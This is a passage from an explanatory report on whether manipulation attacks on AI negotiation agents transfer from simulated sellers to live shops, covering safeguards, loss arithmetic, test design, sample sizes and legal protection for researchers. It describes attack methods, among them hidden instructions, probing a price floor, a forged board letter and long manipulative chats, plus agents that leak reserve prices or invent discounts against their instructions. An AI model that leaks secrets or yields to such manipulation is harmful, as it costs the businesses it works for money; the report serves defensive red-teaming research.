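The model can still make mistakes when it reads and writes messages. It might misread a payment date and give the software the wrong number, or promise the supplier something that the software never priced. The conversation and the contract would then not match, much as the 2019 agent's conversation did not match its recorded division. Pactum's platform generates the contract after an agreement, and this contract determines what the client's systems will carry out, but a supplier could still dispute what the model had promised in the chat.

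Keeping a price limit out of the model's prompt prevents the model from disclosing it, but the other side may find it by trial and error. Suppose the lamp seller's software accepts any offer of $60 or more and lets buyers keep trying. A buyer who starts at $50 and adds a dollar each time will get the lamp for $60. To prevent this, the software has to plan the seller's counteroffers as well as check the final price.

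### What each check stops

**Hidden instructions.** A company can give its model instructions that the other party never sees, such as a price limit and an order to keep it secret. These make the model harder for an outsider to predict, as Pungas found when hidden text overruled his own. But a model may fail to follow its instructions even when nobody is attacking it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* left out all production checks and simply told each agent not to accept a loss-making contract. When GPT-4o-mini, the model from the MIT contest, negotiated with a copy of itself, 36.2% of the negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest ones. Those low rates are encouraging, but no counterpart was trying to make the models break the rule.

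**Price limits in code.** Ordinary code can block such contracts whatever the model writes, provided the limit is correct. A seller can usually base its minimum price on what the goods cost. In the study's supply contracts, however, the buyer's maximum price depended on how much it expected to sell, and buyers had overpaid in 109 of the 138 loss-making cases that the researchers classified. Code that relied on a bad sales forecast would let the same contracts through. A price limit also doesn't cover other concessions, such as free delivery or store credit.

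Poor deals inside the limit may cost more than the deals it blocks would have. Of the value that the study's agents failed to capture, 63.4% was lost through poor terms in deals that were still profitable for both sides, 24.4% through failed negotiations and 12.2% through loss-making deals. These figures measure value that the two sides lost together, not money that one took from the other, so they are only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) simulated hostile buyers. Checking every action before it took effect stopped all the violations they observed, but a price floor alone did not. They didn't test a buyer who works out the floor and keeps its offers there.

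**Independent checks of orders.** Separate software can compare an order with the company's records before anyone ships goods or pays. The British shop avoided honoring a discount code its chatbot had invented this way. Amit (2026) argues in *From Recon to Free Flights* that such software should itself confirm facts like a completed payment instead of trusting the model. This defeats false claims about past payments or promises, as long as the company records both.

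Claims about the outside world are harder to check. A supplier may say its costs have risen, for example, and Pactum says it has an agent that compares such claims with market indices. Pactum (2026) has also announced an agent that checks purchase requests against approved price lists and contract terms, but it does this before a negotiation starts, so it would not catch a bad deal at the end.

**Human approval.** Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that a person approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without approval. A reviewer would probably stop a lamp sale at $55 but, like the owners in Project Deal, might see nothing wrong with one at $62.

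Approving everything is also impractical at scale. Pactum says its system can run 10,000 negotiations at once, and reviewing each for one minute would take about 167 hours. Companies therefore tend to involve people only in exceptional cases. Pactum's system refers anything outside the agreed limits to a buyer. Duvo.ai, another vendor of such software, alerts the retailer when a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers, its chief executive told Modern Retail. A supplier quietly getting a generous deal within the limits would trigger neither check.

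A company may be able to cancel a deal after its agent has agreed to it. This works best when the deal is obviously absurd and the goods haven't left the warehouse. A believable deal is harder to cancel without a dispute, and staff are less likely to notice it in time. Cancelling also can't undo a disclosure, because a supplier that has learned the retailer's highest price will still know it at the next negotiation.

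A rate limit on offers or messages would stop the buyer who adds a dollar at a time, and probably the journalist who used 140 messages to get free snacks. Supplier negotiations already have something like a rate limit, because Pactum's platform confirms the right contact at each supplier and a supplier may have only one contract to discuss. An attack that works on the first message would get past any limit. Rate limits also give attackers a reason to practise on a simulated target, so whether attacks transfer matters most for systems that restrict practice on the live agent.

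Pactum says that its system tracks every action. Staff can use a log of those actions to spot repeated attempts and compare the terms that different suppliers got, though a log alone doesn't prevent an attack. One supplier with unusually good terms would stand out among hundreds of similar contracts, but if many suppliers had learned the same trick, their terms might look normal.

### From a concession to a loss

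An attack of this kind costs the company money only if the agent makes a harmful concession, the concession passes the checks, and the company honours it. The chance of a realised loss is therefore

P(loss) = P(concession) × P(passes the checks, given a concession) × P(honoured, given that it passes)

Suppose an attack wins a concession in 20% of attempts, 10% of those concessions pass the checks, and the company honours half of the ones that pass. In 1,000 attempts, the agent would make 200 concessions, 20 would pass the checks, and the company would lose money on 10. Researchers testing the model alone would report a 20% success rate, while the company would lose money on 1% of attempts.

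The ranking of two attacks can also reverse between the laboratory and the company. In the invented example below, one attack tries to get the lamp seller to accept $55 and the other $62. Ordinary buyers pay $80, so the shop loses $25 if the first attack succeeds and $18 if the second does.

| | Sale at $55 | Sale at $62 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent concedes | 20% | 10% |
| Concession passes the checks | 10% | 100% |
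| Shop honours the sale | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of a realised loss | 1% | 9.5% |
| Average loss per attempt | $0.25 | $1.71 |

In a test of the model alone, the $55 attack succeeds twice as often as the $62 attack and takes more money each time it works. But against the whole system, the $62 attack costs the shop almost seven times as much per attempt. The 10% pass rate for the $55 sale assumes that the checks sometimes fail, perhaps because someone forgot to update the price floor. If the floor were correct and the code worked, that rate would be zero.

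A company can't predict how often its checks will miss attacks from how often they miss ordinary mistakes. Software that catches 90% of the model's accidental errors might still catch none of the deals that an attacker has designed to fit within the limits. The chance that the company honours a deal also depends on how believable the attacker's terms are.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If 2,000 suppliers each tried the same trick once, a system negotiating with all of them at once could lose money to about 20.

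Removing human reviewers can raise the chance of a loss even if the model and the attack stay the same. Revilla and Saenz describe companies moving in stages from software that assists a human negotiator to software that closes deals alone. Suppose in the original example the software lets 30% of harmful concessions through and human reviewers catch two-thirds of those, which gives the 10% pass rate. Without the reviewers, the chance of a loss triples to 3%. A company with no losses so far may have an agent that is easy to manipulate and reviewers who catch its mistakes.

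## What a convincing test of transfer would need

None of the cases so far measured the same attack on a simulated target and then on a production system. Researchers with an operator's permission could run this test using existing methods.

### A finished attack and three buyers

Researchers must finish the attack before they see the new target. They would develop it on a simulated lamp seller, then give a third party a copy and a written definition of success. The copy would be the exact wording for a test of text transfer, or the trained attacker for a test of policy transfer. The trained attacker must not learn from the results. If the attack were not fixed in advance, the researchers could keep adjusting it after each failure, and a success might only show that they had tuned it to the new target.

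Testers should also keep running the attack on the original simulated seller throughout the test. If it stops working there too, the likely cause is a fault in the set-up, such as software that cuts off long messages, and its failure on the new seller is only weak evidence that the attack doesn't transfer.

Three buyers then bargain with every target. The ordinary buyer haggles like a typical customer. The hard bargainer opens low, concedes slowly and is willing to leave, but makes no false claims and never disguises a message as an instruction. The attacker uses the frozen attack. All three need the same budget and the same maximum number of messages, because otherwise the attacker might win just by talking longer.

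The table gives invented average prices for the lamp.

| Ordinary buyer | Hard bargainer | Attacker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $77 | $62 | The attack takes about $15 more off the price than honest haggling does |
| $80 | $63 | $62 | The seller gives way to persistence, and the attack adds almost nothing |
| $62 | $62 | $62 | The seller sells cheaply to everyone |
| $80 | $77 | $79 | The attack doesn't work on this seller |

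Comparing the attacker with the ordinary buyer checks that the seller doesn't simply sell to everyone at a low price, and comparing it with the hard bargainer rules out low offers and patience as the full explanation for the attacker's result. Nobody made that comparison for Inject+Voss.

### One change at a time

The researchers can then move from the laboratory to the shop in four steps, keeping each change as they add the next.

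| What changes | What a weaker attack would suggest |
|---|---|
| The language model | The attack relied on quirks of the original model |
| The goods and terms | It relied on features of the lamp sale |
| The surroundings, on a staging copy | The vendor's instructions or software checks stop it |
| The setting, on the live service | Staff, monitoring or real customer records stop it |

Companies try out changes on a staging copy, which is a duplicate of the production system with no real customers or money. Before the test moves to one, the laboratory seller should switch to the model the vendor uses, and then to the vendor's kind of goods. Otherwise the move would change several things at once.

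The staging copy also lets the vendor add its safeguards one by one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists four that its design left out: approval rules in software, databases for checking costs, escalation procedures, and human sign-off. If the attack works until the vendor turns on the cost database, the researchers know that the database stopped it.

At every step, the test should record separately whether the agent conceded, whether the deal passed the checks and whether the company honoured it, because the chance of a loss depends on all three. Order and payment records show the losses, but someone has to identify the concessions in the conversations, and automatic scoring can be unreliable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play customers in τ-bench, a standard set of customer-service tasks that a program marks as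 passed or failed. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in the tasks. Even so, people should check a random sample of negotiations without knowing which buyer took part.

### How many negotiations

Suppose the hard bargainer gets a harmful concession in 5% of negotiations and the attacker in 10%. To tell these rates apart, each buyer needs *n* negotiations, where

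*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.10, *p*₂ is 0.05 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The test needs 435 negotiations per buyer, or 1,305 for all three.

This assumes that every negotiation is independent, but ten negotiations over the same lamp, or through the same supplier account, tend to turn out alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if negotiations in a group resemble each other no more than any others, and 1 if they all end the same way. With *m* negotiations in each group, the required number grows by a factor of

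1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each buyer needs about 827 negotiations.

Repeating the negotiation over the same lamp 100 times is an inefficient way to reach that total. At the same correlation, each buyer would need 4,742 negotiations in groups of 100. Even a very large group counts for no more than ten independent negotiations, so each buyer needs at least 44 groups. Adjusting for correlation within groups is already normal practice. Anthropic did so for deals by the same person in Project Deal, and Vaccaro and colleagues did so for negotiations that shared an agent or a pair of agents.

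The figure of 827 applies when each group belongs to one buyer. If all three buyers haggle over every lamp, as parallel runs allow, differences between lamps cancel out and about 392 negotiations per buyer would be enough, provided the attack works equally well on every lamp. Having every buyer haggle over the same lamps may be impossible on a live service whose agent remembers earlier customers, since one buyer's tricks could affect the next buyer's price.

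Comparing prices takes fewer negotiations than counting successes. If lamp prices have a standard deviation of $15, about a dozen negotiations per buyer would be enough to detect an $18 reduction, and detecting a $5 reduction would take 142 per buyer.

Showing that an attack has weakened is much harder than detecting its effect on a single target. With the same spread of prices, 36 negotiations per buyer are enough to detect a $10 effect on one target. But if the effect is $10 on the simulated seller and $5 on the shop, detecting that drop takes about 283 negotiations per buyer on each target. A small study might find a clear effect on the simulated seller and an unclear one on the shop, but this would not show that the attack had weakened.

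These calculations depend on guesses about prices and correlations, which a pilot can replace with estimates from data. Vaccaro and colleagues resampled the results of their preliminary round to simulate contests of different sizes, from 5 to 5,000 negotiations per agent, with 1,000 contests at each size. They looked for the smallest size at which the same agent won at least 95% of the time, and between 100 and 200 negotiations per agent was usually enough. Researchers could do the same with a few hundred negotiations on the staging copy.

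### How many systems

An attack that never succeeds may still have a success rate above zero. If its true rate is *p*, it fails in all of *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that gives such a run of failures at least a 5% chance is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%. If the attempts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to only about 158 independent attempts, and the limit would be nearly 2%.

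The formula also applies to the number of systems tested. If the attack fails on ten independently sampled shops, as many as about 26% of all such shops could still be vulnerable. Thousands of further negotiations with the same ten shops would not reduce that figure. The limit falls to 10% with 29 shops and to 5% with 59.

It can therefore make sense to try an attack only a few dozen times on each of many shops. If an attack works 10% of the time on a vulnerable shop, 29 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Making 29 attempts on each of 59 shops takes 1,711 negotiations, and if none succeeded, at most about 5% of shops would be vulnerable at that level. If the researchers made all 1,711 attempts on one shop, they would learn almost nothing about the others. But this design only works for concessions that honest buyers practically never get, such as a sale below the price floor.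 To interpret a $62 sale, the researchers would also need to send an ordinary buyer and a hard bargainer to every shop for comparison.

Independent systems may be hard to find. The several hundred car dealers that used Fullpath's chatbot, for example, would count as closer to one system than to several hundred. Operators who agree to a test may also be more confident in their defences than those who refuse, so a sample of volunteers would probably make production systems look safer than they are.

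### Letting the attacker practise

Xu and colleagues' results with web agents suggest that a frozen attack might fail on a shop that the same attacker could beat after some practice. The test should therefore also have an adaptive arm, in which the attacker adjusts its attack over a fixed number of practice negotiations with the new target, say 200. The researchers then freeze the attack again and score it only on new negotiations.

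The best message's success rate in practice can't serve as the score, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose the attacker tries 20 messages ten times each, and every message has a true success rate of 5%. There is an 83% chance that at least one message succeeds two or more times. An attacker who reported that message's practice score would claim a success rate of at least 20%, which is at least four times the true rate.

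The frozen arm measures how much carries over from the simulation. The adaptive arm measures the shop's vulnerability to someone who can practise on it, which could be high even if the simulation contributed nothing. To separate the two, the researchers could give the same 200 practice negotiations to an attacker with no earlier training. If both attackers reach similar success rates, the simulation mattered little. If the trained attacker needs 20 practice negotiations to reach a level the untrained one reaches after 200, the simulation saved it 180 attempts that the shop might have noticed.

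### Simulated buyers and real people

Having people conduct 827 negotiations for each honest buyer would be slow and expensive, so researchers will want to use language models instead. But recent studies suggest that models are not very good substitutes for customers.

Zhou and colleagues gave 451 people and 31 simulated customers the same 165 airline and retail tasks, and the same agent served them all. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which were politer, provided more details at once and complained less. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, when the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

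An agreeable simulated customer might pay more for a lamp than a person would. If simulated customers pay $80 and people pay $74, an attack that gets the lamp for $62 appears to save $18 but saves only $12 compared with what people pay.

Tests with simulated customers can underestimate an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimate it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) selected 18 of the retail tasks by how often an agent had completed them in five attempts with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five. Part of the difference between the simulated and human results is probably chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may succeed on the sixth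 attempt, even with the same simulated customer. But the choice of simulator also mattered, since success on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead of Sonnet 3.7.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for the second group. A shop's ordinary-buyer baseline should therefore come from people who resemble its own customers.

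Similar average results can hide different ways of bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave groups of language models the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and models up to 62%. But the models offered generous trades that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer and were refused more often. A simulated buyer could pay the same average price as people and still react differently to a refusal. People and models never traded with each other, so the study can't show how they would have treated each other.

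Simulated sellers can be unrealistic too. In Shah and colleagues' simulated house sale, sellers running on three of the small models often revealed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. An attacker that practised on such a seller might learn to ask for that price and wait, but then fail against a shop whose agent keeps it secret.

These results fit a broader pattern. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such comparisons, finds that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people. It also includes an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people played a guessing game differently when their opponents were language models. Customers may haggle differently if they know the seller is a program, so the human buyers in a transfer test should know as much about the seller as the shop's real customers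 do.

Researchers can still use simulated buyers if they correct the results with data from a smaller number of people. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose this for negotiation research in general in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They consider the evidence on human and AI counterparts mixed. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the human sample include every domain and both easy and hard tasks.

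For example, simulated ordinary buyers might pay an average of $84 across 2,000 lamps. For 200 of those lamps, people might pay an average of $80 and the simulated buyers $83. Subtracting the $3 difference from $84 gives an estimate of $81 for people's average price across all the lamps. How much this method reduces the number of human negotiations needed depends on how strongly the human and simulated prices correlate across lamps. With the best statistical weighting and plenty of simulated negotiations, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number by about 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%.

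### Permission and the law

Several companies may have to agree to a live test, because a shop's chatbot often runs on one company's software and another company's model. HackerOne (2026), which connects businesses with outside security testers, has published a standard promise for such testing. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. But the promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a shop's promise would not stop a model provider from closing the researchers' accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that the implicit threat of such bans was discouraging independent safety research.

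Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough for a federal charge under that law. Technical barriers matter too, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so researchers who evade a block on their account would probably be in a weaker position than those who only break written terms. Researchers could still face a civil lawsuit, as WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) points out.

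It is also unclear whether the policy covers bargaining attacks, because it defines good-faith research as work on a security flaw, and an agent that accepts $62 for a lamp may not have one. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

British researchers have less protection. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the government planned a legal defence only for scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation held by about 300 people, carry out the tests personally, and stop as soon as they found a flaw. These details came from people briefed on the plans, so the final law may differ. As described, the defence would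 not cover a trained attacker holding hundreds of negotiations on its own.

Some other countries are more permissive. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) gives a campaign group's list of eight places that already protect researchers. One is Portugal, where researchers must report flaws immediately, avoid harmful actions, and delete data within ten days of the issue being resolved. Germany is also on the list, but its computing society, Gesellschaft für Informatik, still wants changes to the country's computer crime law (*Zeit zu handeln*).

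Most of these rules suit someone who finds a flaw, proves it once and reports it. Anthropic's disclosure terms, which CyberScoop quotes, limit researchers to actions "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability. A transfer test has to continue for hundreds of negotiations after the first success because it measures how often the attack works. General promises are unlikely to be enough, so the researchers will need a written agreement that specifies the accounts, goods, dates and number of attempts. Written authorisation may also help the operator show that a test was not a reportable data breach, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*.

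HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct in advance. For example, they would need to settle whether an attacker may forge a letter from the company's board, as a journalist did in the newsroom trial.

### Protecting staff and customers

To measure whether staff honour a deal, the researchers have to hide from them that it is a test. A hidden test could embarrass staff or get them into trouble. The operator could announce a period in which tests will happen, without giving exact dates, and promise not to use the results in anyone's appraisal. Staff might then check deals more carefully than usual. The operator could estimate this effect by comparing how many ordinary deals staff reject before and after the announcement.

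The operator should set aside the goods for the test, so that no real customer misses out on them, and cap the total value at risk. The attacker should not impersonate an actual supplier, because this might harm the supplier's relationship with the company. If staff honour a bad deal, the researchers record the loss and then return the goods or money. The operator also has to remove the test from its sales records and from any notes the agent keeps. Otherwise, the agent might act on a false claim from the test when it deals with real customers.

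The operator should get the results first, but the software supplier and the model provider need them too, because the same weakness may affect other shops. OpenAI rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic asks researchers in its terms to coordinate the timing of publication. The researchers can publish the design, the counts and the software versions without the wording of the attack. Other teams could then check the statistics but not repeat the test, though the third party that holds the frozen copy could let approved teams use it.

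### What the results would settle

The clearest evidence for transfer would be a frozen attack that outperforms both the ordinary buyer and the hard bargainer on the new target by more than a margin set in advance. Only success on the live service would show transfer to deployment. If the agent conceded but the company lost nothing, the attack would have transferred to the agent without getting past the rest of the system. One vulnerable shop would be enough to show that transfer can happen, but researchers would need to test many shops to estimate how common it is.

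A test that fails to find an effect is evidence against transfer only if it rules out an effect as large as the margin. Suppose the margin is $5, and the attack still works on the original simulated seller. If the attacker pays $1 less than the hard bargainer at the shop, with a 95% confidence interval from $2 more to $4 less, the test has ruled out a $5 saving. If the interval runs from $6 more to $8 less, the test was too small to settle the question.

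Several striking results would also not show whether attacks transfer. A screenshot of a chatbot agreeing to sell a car for $1 doesn't show how many other attempts failed. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. If an attack succeeds only in the adaptive arm, the shop is vulnerable, but the attacker may have learned everything it needed from the shop rather than from the simulation.

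A finding about a production system strictly applies only until the operator changes the model, the instructions or the checks, which may have taken only a day in Watsonville. At 100 negotiations a day, testing three buyers in 827 negotiations each would take 25 days. The researchers should mix the three buyers throughout that period so that an update affects them all equally. They should also repeat a few fixed conversations every day to detect unannounced changes.

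Academic publication takes far longer than that. Qian and colleagues' main models dated from May 2024, but their study appeared at a conference in March 2026. Companies also retire old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which τ-bench had used, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. Researchers can avoid losing their original target by building it on an open-weight model and keeping a copy. They could then run the same frozen attack on the shop again after each update. If it kept working, the weakness would not depend on a single version of the model, and the finding would be more useful to other shops.
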